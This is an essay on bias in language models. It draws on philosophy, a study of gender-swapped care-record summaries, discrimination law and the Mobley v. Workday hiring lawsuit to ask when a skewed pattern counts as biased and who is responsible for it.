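The same pattern can be fair in one place and unfair in another, depending on the social arrangement. In *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, the philosopher Sally Haslanger (2017) imagines a city with money for six public swimming pools. Most people live in crowded housing projects in the south-east, while the north consists of large houses, many with their own pools. Spacing the public pools evenly across the map, though it sounds fair, would favour the people who need them least, and nobody could discover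 this from the rule alone. Similarly, a habit of making fictional surgeons men may do harm where women struggle to enter surgery and none where most surgeons are women.

### Four theories under one label

Several theories fit this account, and they explain the disadvantage differently. Haslanger's begins with what makes a good explanation. In *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, Haslanger (2015) borrows an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give a class one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. She wrote an original and thoughtful exam, but that doesn't explain her grade, because other students could have done the same and still missed the A. A good explanation has to mention the grading rule and that her exam was the best.

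Haslanger applies this to a couple, Larry and Lisa, in an example that draws on Susan Moller Okin and Ann Cudd. They are equally talented and experienced, and neither is prejudiced about gender roles. They have a baby and can't afford childcare. Women where they live earn on average 75% of what men earn, so it makes financial sense for Lisa to cut back her work. Larry then gains experience, which gives him more power in the relationship. Employers who see many couples do the same expect women to leave and reserve the better-paid jobs for men. This maintains the pay gap, so the disadvantage persists without prejudice from either partner. "Lisa chose to stay at home" is true, but it explains as little as Mary's good exam did.

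Language enters this account through what Haslanger calls a cultural technē, the shared concepts, stereotypes and scripts that people use to make sense of things and act together. *Political Epistemology and Social Critique* describes an ideology as a cultural technē "gone wrong", for instance because it organises people in unjust ways. People absorb it much as they absorb a language, and it both shapes and is shaped by material conditions. If people expect surgeons to be men, fewer women may train as surgeons, and the next generation will see few women surgeons and form the same expectation. A model's stories could contribute to this kind of cycle, but whether they do is an empirical question.

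In *The Politics of Language*, Beaver and Stanley (2023) treat associations as part of a word's meaning. They call the things that tend to accompany a word's use, including emotions and social practices, its "resonances". In *Raising hell*, a short paper drawn from the book, they make the strength of a resonance proportional to how much the word raises the probability of the thing. If 55% of the workers in a corpus are men, but 70% of the surgeons are, the word "surgeon" raises the probability that a worker is a man by 15 percentage points. Language models learn such frequencies, although Beaver and Stanley's resonances also include much that never appears in text, such as how people feel and behave when they hear a word.

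One of Beaver and Stanley's examples is "super-predator". In a 1996 magazine article, John DiIulio Jr. used the word for young offenders and predicted 270,000 more "young predators" on American streets within two decades. Violent crime kept falling. But the word suggested that these teenagers should be treated like deadly enemies, and Beaver and Stanley think it helped bring in harsher laws, though they concede the effect is hard to quantify.

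Their theory blurs the line between conventional meaning and structural significance, because it counts social effects as part of a word's conventional function. Some distinctions that are easy to draw on the older view are hard to draw on theirs. *'Good Vibrations'*, a critical notice of the book, warns that it may offer little to philosophers interested in how the meanings of words combine into the meaning of a sentence. "Women are worse drivers" and "women are not worse drivers" contain almost the same words with almost the same associations, but only the first is a sexist claim.

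The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means treating them as having lower worth while having the power to put them down. The motive doesn't matter. A school that seats pupils by race demeans them even if the head teacher only wants an orderly hall, whereas seating them by surname doesn't. Yun, Wagner and Heilinger (2024) apply this account to language models in *It is not About Bias but Discrimination*. They say that a model that writes about more cat lovers than dog lovers raises no concern, because that skew isn't demeaning.

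As a case that does demean, Yun and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Li Lucy and David Bamman, in which GPT-3 continued sentences from 402 contemporary novels. The model linked female characters with family, emotions and body parts, and male characters with politics, war, sports and crime. Yun and colleagues argue that this repeats a long history of reducing women to their appearance, and that models have the power needed to demean because organisations use them for everything from debt collection to companionship. The argument about power is weaker, because a story that someone reads for fun has little of the authority that a head teacher has over pupils, however many people use the model.

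Hellman's view also differs from the definition of structural significance because it depends on an act's capacity to lower people's status, not on whether the act does so. A pattern could therefore be demeaning before it had disadvantaged anyone.

The fourth theory comes from psychology. In *The Bias of Crowds* (2017), Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg reviewed tests of implicit bias, which measure how readily people make associations such as linking Black faces with unpleasant words. A person's score can change considerably within weeks and only weakly predicts their behaviour. Regional averages are much more stable and correlate with racial disparities in those regions. Payne and colleagues conclude that the tests measure settings better than they measure individuals, because a setting keeps bringing the same associations to mind for the people in it.

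Paul Connor and Ellen Evers objected in 2020 that averaging removes noise whatever its source, so regional averages would look just as stable if bias were a lasting personal trait that the tests measured badly. Language models show something like both a lasting trait and an effect of setting. Their stories vary, but the learned probability behind them is steady. The setting also affects their output. In one test, adding an irrelevant sentence about a customer changed the pronoun that models used for a mechanic.

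### Care records with only the gender changed

Health and care services in Britain and the United States have begun to use language models to summarize case notes, which can run to decades of entries. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether such summaries depend on the person's gender. It used notes that social workers at a London local authority wrote between 2010 and 2020 about older people's needs.

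Rickman had Llama 3, a model from Meta, write a second version of each note with only the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". Rickman excluded notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, because changing the gender would have changed the situation. After a check that both versions had matching sentences, 617 pairs remained, of which 361 had originally described women. Four models then summarised every version at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were BART and T5, both from 2019, and Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024.

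The standard was counterfactual fairness. A system meets it if its output for a person would have been the same had the person belonged to another group and nothing else had differed. For summaries, this means that

P(summary | record, woman) = P(summary | record, man)

for every possible summary. Nobody can check all possible summaries, so Rickman compared the tone and the word counts of the two sets.

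Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Gemma showed many, and the table gives some of them.

| In Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The gap for "text" arose because Gemma more often opened women's summaries with phrases like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", while men's summaries began with the man himself. The gap in health terms is small on average. Across the 3,702 summaries Gemma wrote for each gender, the men's contained about one extra physical health term in every five or six summaries.

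Individual pairs of summaries could differ much more. After a fall, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications". Another summary described an 84-year-old man living alone as having a complex medical history and poor mobility. When the same record was for a woman, the summary described her as independent "despite her limitations". The models almost never invented a diagnosis. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented ones in all 29,616 summaries, so the differences came mainly from what Gemma left out about women.

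A care manager who read that a woman had suffered health complications after a fall would have no reason to object, because the summary is vague but true. The problem is visible only when her summary is compared with the man's, which no manager would see because he is hypothetical.

Such summaries could still lead to unequal care. Suppose a manager with no prejudice against women gives priority to anyone whose summary contains the word "complex". If the word never appears twice in one summary, Gemma's counts imply that the manager would give priority to about 45 of every 1,000 men and 28 of every 1,000 women, even though their records are the same.

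Rickman measured the words and tone of the summaries, and inferred the risk to care from the fact that services allocate help by need and managers rely on written records. The effect on care is hypothetical, because no manager in the study read the summaries or awarded any care. An in-person assessment might correct a misleading first impression, though Rickman thinks it optimistic to expect it to do so completely.

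The measurements are also limited because the notes were much shorter than a full care record, and both of the newer models are small and now out of date. Rickman found similar differences in about 400 invented notes, which makes a chance result less likely, but also cites other work in which Llama 3 showed more gender bias when summarising text based on Wikipedia, so a model that shows no bias on one task may still show it on another. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that 93.7% of the 16 studies that tested medical uses for gender bias found it. In one of them, GPT-3.5 used more words for assertiveness and achievement in recommendation letters for men.

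Gemma's results best illustrate how the harm from a skew depends on what people use the text for. Two automatic measures rated its summaries of women as more positive than those of men. In a service that gives help to those who seem to need it, a cheerful description can mean that someone doesn't get a visit, while in a job reference it would be an advantage. A researcher who equated bias with negative tone would conclude that Gemma was biased against men, but nobody can tell from the text alone which group the skew will hurt.

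### A million surgeons and a single one

On this account, the million stories in which nine out of ten surgeons are men may or may not be biased, depending on how they affect people. Surgery is a prestigious, well-paid profession that long excluded women. If the stories lead readers to expect surgeons to be men, and that expectation affects who applies for training or whom patients trust, the pattern is biased. If a company generated the same stories to test a computer and deleted them unread, the pattern would not be biased, because it would have affected no one.

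Identical outputs can be biased in one case and not in another, as in the swimming pool example. The account also explains why skews of equal size need not be equally bad. Olmo 3's stories overrepresent women in most occupations compared with labour statistics. This skew would count as biased only if it worked against some group, for example by strengthening the expectation that women will do the badly paid caring jobs.

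The single story about a male surgeon is harder to fault. An even-handed model would also make the surgeon a man half the time, and a novelist might have good reasons to do so. Even a reader who knows the story came from the skewed model can't say that this surgeon should have been a woman.

It makes more sense to say that a model's tendency to produce stories about male surgeons may be biased than to call any single story biased. Each story does contribute a little to the impression that surgeons are men, but a story about a male surgeon from an even-handed model has exactly the same effect on its reader. If that effect made a story biased, all stories about male surgeons would be biased, including those in a perfectly balanced collection.

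Texts with many readers are an exception. A single story in a textbook that every medical student has to read can form a pattern by itself, because it is repeated with each student who reads it.

### When the pattern is accurate

The structural objection to the model's stories is that they help keep surgery a mostly male profession. The fact that most surgeons are men in many countries is a good reply to the claim that the stories misrepresent the profession, but it doesn't answer this objection.

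Haslanger argues that a successful ideology isn't always false, because it helps create the facts that seem to justify it. Most people who care for children and elderly relatives are women. Anyone can observe this, and people then cite it as a reason to leave the caring to women. The employers who expect Lisa to leave work are also relying on an accurate generalisation, and its accuracy is part of what keeps her pay low.

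Facts can also mislead when other relevant facts are left out. The philosopher Tommie Shelby uses the example of the belief that Black women on welfare are poor because they are lazy and irresponsible. McKeever's *Ideology and Intersectionality* explains that, in Shelby's view, such a belief survives because some of what people observe seems to fit it, as long as they ignore bad housing, bad schools and a lack of jobs. Gemma's summaries are similarly selective when they mention a woman's complications but omit her delirium.

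Even the decision to match the facts involves a value judgement. Yun and colleagues describe two options for a model in an unjust world, using imaginary places from Oisín Deery and Katherine Bailey. In Fantasy Land, the model follows an ideal that the world doesn't meet, such as equal numbers of men and women in every job. In Dilemma Land, it matches the world as it is, including the injustice. Researchers who test models against national labour statistics have chosen Dilemma Land. Yun and colleagues argue that this choice is no more neutral than the other, because it treats reproducing the status quo as the goal.

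Thomas Kelly's definition of bias as systematic departure from a genuine norm helps separate these disputes. Rudolph and colleagues point out that the norm may concern truth or fairness. They imagine Bob, who assumes his colleague Jan needs help with a video call because she is elderly. Even if elderly people in the United States were generally bad with computers, Jan might have just moved from Europe, where elderly people might be excellent with them. Bob would then be applying a true generalisation where it doesn't hold. A generalisation that holds everywhere, such as the one about women's height, can still be unfair to a particular basketball player.

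A model can be both accurate and biased if it meets a norm of accuracy but violates a norm of equal treatment. Kelly's definition doesn't determine which norm should apply to a story about a surgeon. Someone who wants fiction to match the workforce and someone who wants an even split can both use it.

Accuracy still matters when users ask for facts. If someone asks what share of surgeons are women, a model that answered "half" would be wrong and would hide the inequality from a person who might want to change it. Deery and Bailey similarly worry that removing bias from a model can make society look fairer than it is. Yun and colleagues think perpetuating injustice is the greater danger. The care records involve no such conflict, because mentioning a woman's delirium would make her summary both fairer and more informative.

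### Whether anything could count as structural

A critic may suspect that anyone with enough imagination can connect any pattern with some disadvantage. McKeever raises a similar doubt about "ideology", noting that philosophers have applied the word to, among other things, National Socialism, the belief that seventh-grade girls who wear crop tops are cute, and analytic political philosophy. McKeever questions whether these have anything in common, and adds that Marx, from whom the modern use of the term descends, never clearly defined it. McKeever doesn't consider this a strong argument, since philosophers also disagree about what "meaning" is but still use the word.

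Defining ideology as whatever sustains injustice also risks circularity, because saying that injustice persists because of ideology then explains nothing. Haslanger replies that the explanation lies in the whole loop. For example, a thermostat set at 68°F doesn't explain why a room stays warm unless one also describes the heating.

The same demand can limit what counts as bias. Someone who calls a pattern biased should name the group and the disadvantage, describe how the pattern contributes to it, and say what would be different without the pattern. The case for bias in the care records comes close to meeting this demand. The group is older women, the disadvantage is less care, and the pattern would contribute to it through a manager who decides from a summary. Only the manager's behaviour is still unknown. The surgeon stories would lead to a disadvantage through many more steps, each of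 which needs evidence. Nobody has suggested that the surplus of cat lovers disadvantages anyone.

McKeever's main objection is about intersectionality, the idea that people who belong to several disadvantaged groups face more than the sum of the separate disadvantages. If racist ideology sustains racial oppression and sexist ideology sustains the oppression of women, it is unclear what sustains the additional oppression of Black women.

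This problem also arises in testing. Suppose that, for equally ill people, a model's summaries mention on average 12 health problems for white men, 11 for white women, 11 for Black men and 8 for Black women. The gaps for white women and Black men are one each, and adding them would predict 10 for Black women. Tests that looked at each gap separately would therefore underestimate how much the summaries leave out about Black women. An account based on the effects of patterns can treat Black women as a group in their own right, but this means testing many groups. Two genders, five ethnic groups and three age bands already make 30 combinations.

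### Bias without ill will

Some philosophers would not apply words such as "racist" or "sexist" to skewed patterns that nobody intended. In *The Heart of Racism* (1996), Jorge Garcia argued that racism is a vice, a form of ill will or disregard towards people because of their race, and that institutions are racist when such attitudes shape how they work. Course notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare quote his remark that institutional racism "can exist without actually functioning to harm anyone". On this view, racism depends on attitudes rather than effects, so harm done without ill will is some other kind of wrong.

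If Garcia is right, and the same account applies to sexism, neither Gemma nor the imagined care manager has done anything sexist. The distinction matters because a manager who despises women, one who has never thought about the issue, and one who trusts a faulty summary have gone wrong in different ways and need different remedies. Calling all three sexist weakens the charge against the first and is unfair to the third.

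Shelby replies that an account based on ill will cannot show how people who feel no hatred become complicit in racial oppression. Shelby also argues that it is difficult to identify a racist attitude without mentioning racist beliefs, and so prefers to treat racism as an ideology. Garcia has since defended the ill-will account. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue*, which opens a collection of papers on racism, one objection Garcia answers is that the account wrongly separates intention from belief.

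The dispute matters less for bias than for racism. People already call coins and samples biased, though these have no will, and Kelly's definition covers them. One can therefore agree with Garcia about racism and still call Gemma's summaries biased, but one cannot then infer from the bias that somebody is to blame. Some laws against discrimination also apply on the basis of effects, without requiring a bad motive.

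### Evidence about readers

The claim that a pattern keeps a group at a disadvantage is causal, and counting pronouns can't provide the evidence it needs. The evidence required depends on how the pattern is supposed to work. *Social structural explanation*, a survey of the philosophical debate, distinguishes structural explanations that are independent of psychology from those that aren't. The philosopher Lauren Ross argues that a social structure can explain an outcome by acting as a causal constraint.

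A summary can affect a care manager's decision without changing the manager's mind about women. The manager only needs to believe each summary's description of one person, and that information limits which decisions look reasonable. Researchers could test this by randomly giving managers the male or female summary of the same records and comparing how much care they award. The surgeon stories, by contrast, would have an effect only if they changed readers' expectations about surgeons or readers' own ambitions.

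Experiments suggest that a biased system can influence people's decisions, depending on the form of its output. In 2022 Hammaad Adam and colleagues had 954 people, 438 of them clinicians, decide whether to send medical help or the police to men in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions did not depend on the man's race or religion. When a biased system recommended the police more often for Black or Muslim men, both clinicians and non-clinicians tended to follow it. When the system only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending a response, their decisions stayed even-handed.

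Adam and colleagues' participants read a description of each case as well as the flag, so they could judge the flag against it. A manager who reads a summary in place of the full record has nothing to compare it with. This result is therefore less reassuring about summaries, even though they describe people without recommending anything.

Model text can also shift opinions. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected what people wrote and what they said they thought in a survey afterwards. But it suggested text supporting one side of the question they were writing about, which is very different from using a particular pronoun in a story about an operation.

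The closest evidence for the surgeon stories comes from human-written text. In 2015 Dries Vervecken and Bettina Hannover reported two classroom experiments with 591 primary school pupils who spoke Dutch or German. In both languages, the masculine plural of a job title can stand for everyone who does the job. The pupils were more confident that they could do traditionally male jobs when they heard the titles in both masculine and feminine forms than when they heard only the masculine. So a small difference in wording can affect how children see their own prospects, at least for a short time, even without any claim about who can do a job.

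Pictures can have a similar effect. People who had searched for images of workers misjudged ages slightly more in line with stereotypes. Neither experiment tracked participants' later careers or used stories written by a language model. A reader may see only one or two of the surgeon stories, among many other stories, films and real doctors. A fair estimate of the stories' influence would need to compare people who use a skewed model for months with people who use a balanced one, because either model could produce a single story with a male surgeon.

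## Law and responsibility when nobody intended the skew

Judges dealt with unintended unequal effects long before language models existed. American judges use two tests for discrimination. Under the first, a decision is discriminatory only if someone made it because of people's sex or race. Under the second, a practice can be unlawful because it excludes more of one group than another without good reason, regardless of intent.

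### Two tests for discrimination

Helen Feeney worked for the state of Massachusetts for 12 years and kept taking exams for better jobs. In 1971 she got the second-highest score on the exam for a post with the Board of Dental Examiners, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans. State law put every veteran who passed ahead of everyone else. Military rules had kept all but a few women from becoming veterans, so the law mostly benefited men.

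In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the veterans' preference law by seven votes to two. The majority accepted that the legislators must have known that most veterans were men. But Feeney had to show that they chose the preference at least partly "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its effect on women. The majority said an inevitable effect can support an inference about purpose but did not treat it as proof, and here the legitimate aim of helping veterans explained the effect. By Justice Stevens's count, the law disadvantaged 1,867,000 men who weren't veterans as well as 2,954,000 women.

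Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that a legislature that wants to help one group may also want to hold back another, and that courts often cannot tell which purpose was dominant. *Intent & Equal Protection* (1983), a law review article, argued that the decision had made the intent test virtually useless for detecting race and gender discrimination. That claim seems too strong for an employer who puts a prejudice in writing, but it fits cases where a rule with a respectable purpose has an unequal effect.

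The test in *Feeney* is an intent-based account of the broader kind, because it looks at what people aim to do. It comes from the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which binds governments. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 binds employers, and the Supreme Court had already taken a different approach under that statute.

Duke Power, a North Carolina company, required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Employees without diplomas who had started before the rule were doing the work well. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that good intentions do not excuse requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and don't measure ability to do the job.

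Lawyers call this disparate impact. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts. A case has up to three steps:

1. The applicant identifies a practice and shows that it causes an unequal effect.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
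3. The applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer as well with a less unequal effect, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

European Union law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. A 2006 directive on equal treatment at work applies it to any apparently neutral rule or practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule or practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

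### A résumé screener

Suppose an American hospital group buys a program that uses a language model to score résumés for surgical jobs from 1 to 100, based on how well they fit the post. The vendor removes names and pronouns. But the model was trained on text in which surgeons are mostly men, and it gives slightly higher scores to résumés that resemble men's in their hobbies, career gaps and choice of verbs. Neither the vendor nor the hospital group wanted this or knows about it.

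Suppose a screener selects 180 of 600 men for interviews (30%) and 80 of 400 women (20%). Guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of unequal effect. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, so it falls below that threshold. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a gap this large would arise less than once in a thousand times if men and women had equal prospects. With a tenth as many applicants (18 of 60 men and 8 of 40 women selected), the ratio would be the same, but chance would produce such a gap about a quarter of the time.

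The ratio also depends on how many people the hospital interviews. Suppose men's and women's scores each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the women's average is 0.32 standard deviations lower, which gives the rates above. The table shows how the ratio changes when the hospital moves the cut-off and the scores stay the same.

| Cut-off | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
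| Lenient | 80% | 70% | 0.88 |
| As above | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Strict | 5% | 2.5% | 0.50 |

The same skew passes the four-fifths comparison at a lenient cut-off but fails it badly at a strict one. A vendor who tested the program at an employer that interviews most applicants could honestly report no problem even though the hospital would still have a problem.

Under the *Feeney* test, the women would probably lose, because nobody chose the screener in order to pass fewer women. Even a manager who had seen the figures and kept the screener to save time would be acting in spite of its effect on women.

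A claimant might avoid having to prove intent by showing that the screener itself sorts people by gender. The justices in *Feeney* considered whether the law did this, openly or covertly, before they looked for a purpose. Researchers could give the screener pairs of résumés that differ only in signs of gender, much as Rickman did with care records. If the scores within a pair differed, the program would be treating applicants differently because of their apparent sex, though no person had decided that it should. A court would then have to decide whether a pattern in a model's weights counts as the employer's own classification.

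The women have a much better case under the *Griggs* test. They can point to the screener and the two selection rates, and the hospital must then show that the scores are related to how well someone performs as a surgeon. That may be difficult, because a résumé can resemble those of past surgeons even if its writer is no better at operating. If the hospital found that high scorers had fewer complications during surgery, it might win, unless the women could identify an equally good method that passed more women.

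This test is close to the structural account of bias, since it concerns what a practice does to a group, but it is narrower. It covers decisions about jobs, so it wouldn't apply to the million stories about surgeons, which involve no such decision.

### The order against disparate impact

President Trump's April 2025 order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed all agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, citing the section of Title VII that contains the test. It directed the attorney general to start repealing related rules and to look for grounds to challenge state laws.

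The order describes disparate impact as a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" that arises from differences in outcomes and pushes employers into racial balancing. It overstates the presumption, because an employer can defend a practice that is related to the job. The worry about balancing is better founded. The hospital could reach the four-fifths line by interviewing 16 more women (96 of 400 is 24%), and might never find out what was wrong with the scores. But Title VII already forbids employers to adjust employment test results by sex or to use different cut-offs for men and women, so a lawful repair has to change the screener itself.

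Federal enforcement then shrank. *Trump’s Executive Order*, a critique by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, says the order pushed agencies to drop pending cases and to ask courts to lift settlements they had already won. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moved to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed the disparate impact test from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

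A president can't repeal an act of Congress, however, and the test remains in Title VII. The women in the example could no longer expect much help from the federal government, but they could still sue.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells recruitment software, in February 2023. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and was rejected every time. BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that some rejections came within hours. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's AI learns which applicants are desirable from employers' existing workforces, and so may reproduce their biases. Workday disputes this. The allegation closely resembles the case of the screener, although the disputed features rank and match applicants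 and don't necessarily work like a chatbot.

In July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) go ahead. According to the law firm Proskauer, the number and speed of the rejections, together with the allegation of biased training data, were enough for the disparate-impact claim to continue. The claim of intentional discrimination failed. Midpage's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, records the argument that Workday knew or should have known about the effects, but the judge wanted facts showing that it intended them.

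Judge Rita Lin has mostly ruled for the plaintiffs since then. In May 2025, three weeks after the president's order, Lin allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin reasoned that common evidence can settle the central issue, whether the system has a disparate impact on them. In March 2026, HR Dive reported, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring such claims. Workday asked to appeal that point early, and Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Lin refused in July.

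In a June 2026 ruling, Judge Lin let stand one plaintiff's allegation that hiring algorithms can pick up indirect signs of disability, such as medical leave or gaps in employment that look like treatment and recovery, and screen people out on that basis. Lin also allowed claims under California law, which can make Workday directly liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are liable too (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

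No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates. In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and Workday filed its reply on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the arguments. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday says that for the great majority there is no evidence that its AI features scored or ranked them. It says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that the plaintiffs' own expert declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

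The last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applications are rejected with or without the AI features. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness's figures for 2024 of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. People who join a lawsuit about rejections will have had plenty from employers that use the features and from employers that don't. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants succeed with the features on and off. The plaintiffs may not be able to make that comparison, because Workday says the data they obtained don't include age. A hearing on both of Workday's requests is due on 9 March 2027.

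### Rules for developers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to address bias before it causes harm, whereas discrimination suits come afterward. The Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm people's fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. This duty applies whether or not the developer intended the bias. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct a bias.

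As passed, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring and other listed uses, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The duties already apply unless that postponement is in force, in which case developers have about another year.

Examining data is a limited way to find skew. An inspector could easily miss indirect associations like the one in the phlebologist example, and a vendor may have built its screener on a model that another company trained on trillions of tokens. Counting who gets an interview takes less work and is more direct, but someone has to run the screener first.

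The second US order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025, also in the Federal Register), covers the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful when users want facts, and they must be ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality clause, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

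An undisclosed instruction to push one view of a political topic, like the one Grok received in May 2025, would fit this wording well, but a skew that a model picks up from its corpus does not, since nobody encoded it intentionally and a ratio of pronouns is hardly a judgement. The preceding sentence more broadly requires models to be neutral tools that do not "manipulate responses" in favour of dogmas, but "manipulate" also suggests that somebody did something. The truthfulness condition would cover a model that gave the wrong figure for the share of surgeons who are women, but not the sex a model gives a surgeon in a story.

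The omission oddly leaves a developer who corrects a skew more exposed under the order than one who does nothing. If nine-tenths of the surgeons in a model's stories are male, a developer who leaves them that way has encoded nothing, but one who trains the model towards an even split has acted on purpose. The order treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a dogma and describes this as including "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". The developer could probably still make the correction by disclosing it, because the order lets vendors comply by publishing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

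The guidance for agencies partly fills the gap. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) lets agencies ask vendors for the results of bias evaluations, such as tests with paired prompts on political topics. These tests can reveal a skew whether or not anyone intended it. But agencies are not required to ask for the results, and the guidance sets no threshold comparable to the four-fifths rule. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

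### Foresight, warnings and failure to test

Discrimination law can require an employer to change a practice without a finding that anyone behaved badly. Moral blame usually depends more on what people knew. Suppose a hospital uses a program to screen job applicants. In the first month nobody looks at its results, and in the second an analyst sends the head of recruitment the selection rates for men and women. The program hasn't changed and passes the same share of women in both months. But if the head of recruitment reads the message and does nothing, he or she is now to blame in a way that nobody was in the first month.

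The head of recruitment still doesn't want fewer women surgeons. Many philosophers accept that harm caused as a foreseen side effect can be easier to justify than harm caused on purpose, but they still think it needs a justification. Saving a few hours of reading is a poor reason to let qualified women lose interviews, so having acted "in spite of" that harm may defeat a constitutional claim and still be a weak moral defence.

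Responsibility for the first month is harder to judge, because nobody knew about the skew. The natural charge is negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test, under which a precaution is due if it costs less than the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

Suppose the women are as well qualified as the men and the hospital interviews 260 people either way. Equal rates would give women 104 interviews instead of 80, so they lose 24 because of the screener. If each lost interview is valued at $1,000 and the chance of such a skew, before anyone has checked, is one in five, the expected loss is 0.2 × 24 × $1,000 = $4,800. Under Hand's rule, the hospital should therefore have made a check that cost $3,000. The $1,000 figure is arbitrary, and the rule ignores who bears the loss, but the calculation shows why not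 knowing about a skew is a poor excuse when checking for it is cheap.

Researchers have published evidence of gender skews in language technology since at least 2016, so a vendor in 2026 can hardly call one unforeseeable. The age gap in ChatGPT's invented résumés would have been much harder to foresee. But a developer can know that some objectionable skew is likely without knowing which, and it then owes people a reasonable range of tests.

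Some philosophers doubt that negligence is blameworthy at all. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue, roughly, that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance, and that this blame must trace back to an occasion when they knowingly did wrong. If the vendor's engineers never thought about testing, there may be no such occasion. George Sher replies that a failure to notice can be a person's own fault when it comes from their attitudes and habits of attention. Sher's view fits ordinary judgements better, since people blame a driver who forgets a child in a hot car even if the driver never thought of the child. On either view, blame again depends on states of mind, but the relevant ones are knowledge and inattention, so someone can be to blame without having meant anything about women.

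Another objection is that too many people contributed for any of them to be responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The screener's skew came from thousands of authors, the people who collected and filtered their text, engineers, raters, the vendor and the hospital. In the invented corpus of 1,000 sentences, removing one author's "he" sentence would lower the share of "he" from 70% to 69.97%. If responsibility requires both knowing about a harm and being able to prevent it, perhaps nobody had enough knowledge or control to be responsible.

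This is right about the people who wrote the training text, since it would be absurd to blame someone for writing truthfully about Dr Hale. But others can be responsible for failing to check for a problem they didn't cause. A restaurant that serves spoiled fish can't excuse itself by pointing out how many boats, lorries and warehouses the fish passed through. The hospital has the selection rates, and the vendor can run its program on matched résumés, so both could have discovered the skew without tracing where it began.

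The objection is more serious where each party reasonably expects another to do the checking. The vendor may assume employers will watch their own results, while employers assume the vendor tested its product. Workday's position that its customers make the decisions shows how such a dispute can arise. A rule that assigns responsibility in advance, as the AI Act does, removes much of this difficulty for hiring.

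It is less clear what a developer owes over the surgeon stories. Counting the pronouns takes as little effort as counting interviews, so ignorance would be no better an excuse. But nobody can yet quantify the harm to readers, so Hand's rule can't determine how much a developer should spend on preventing it.
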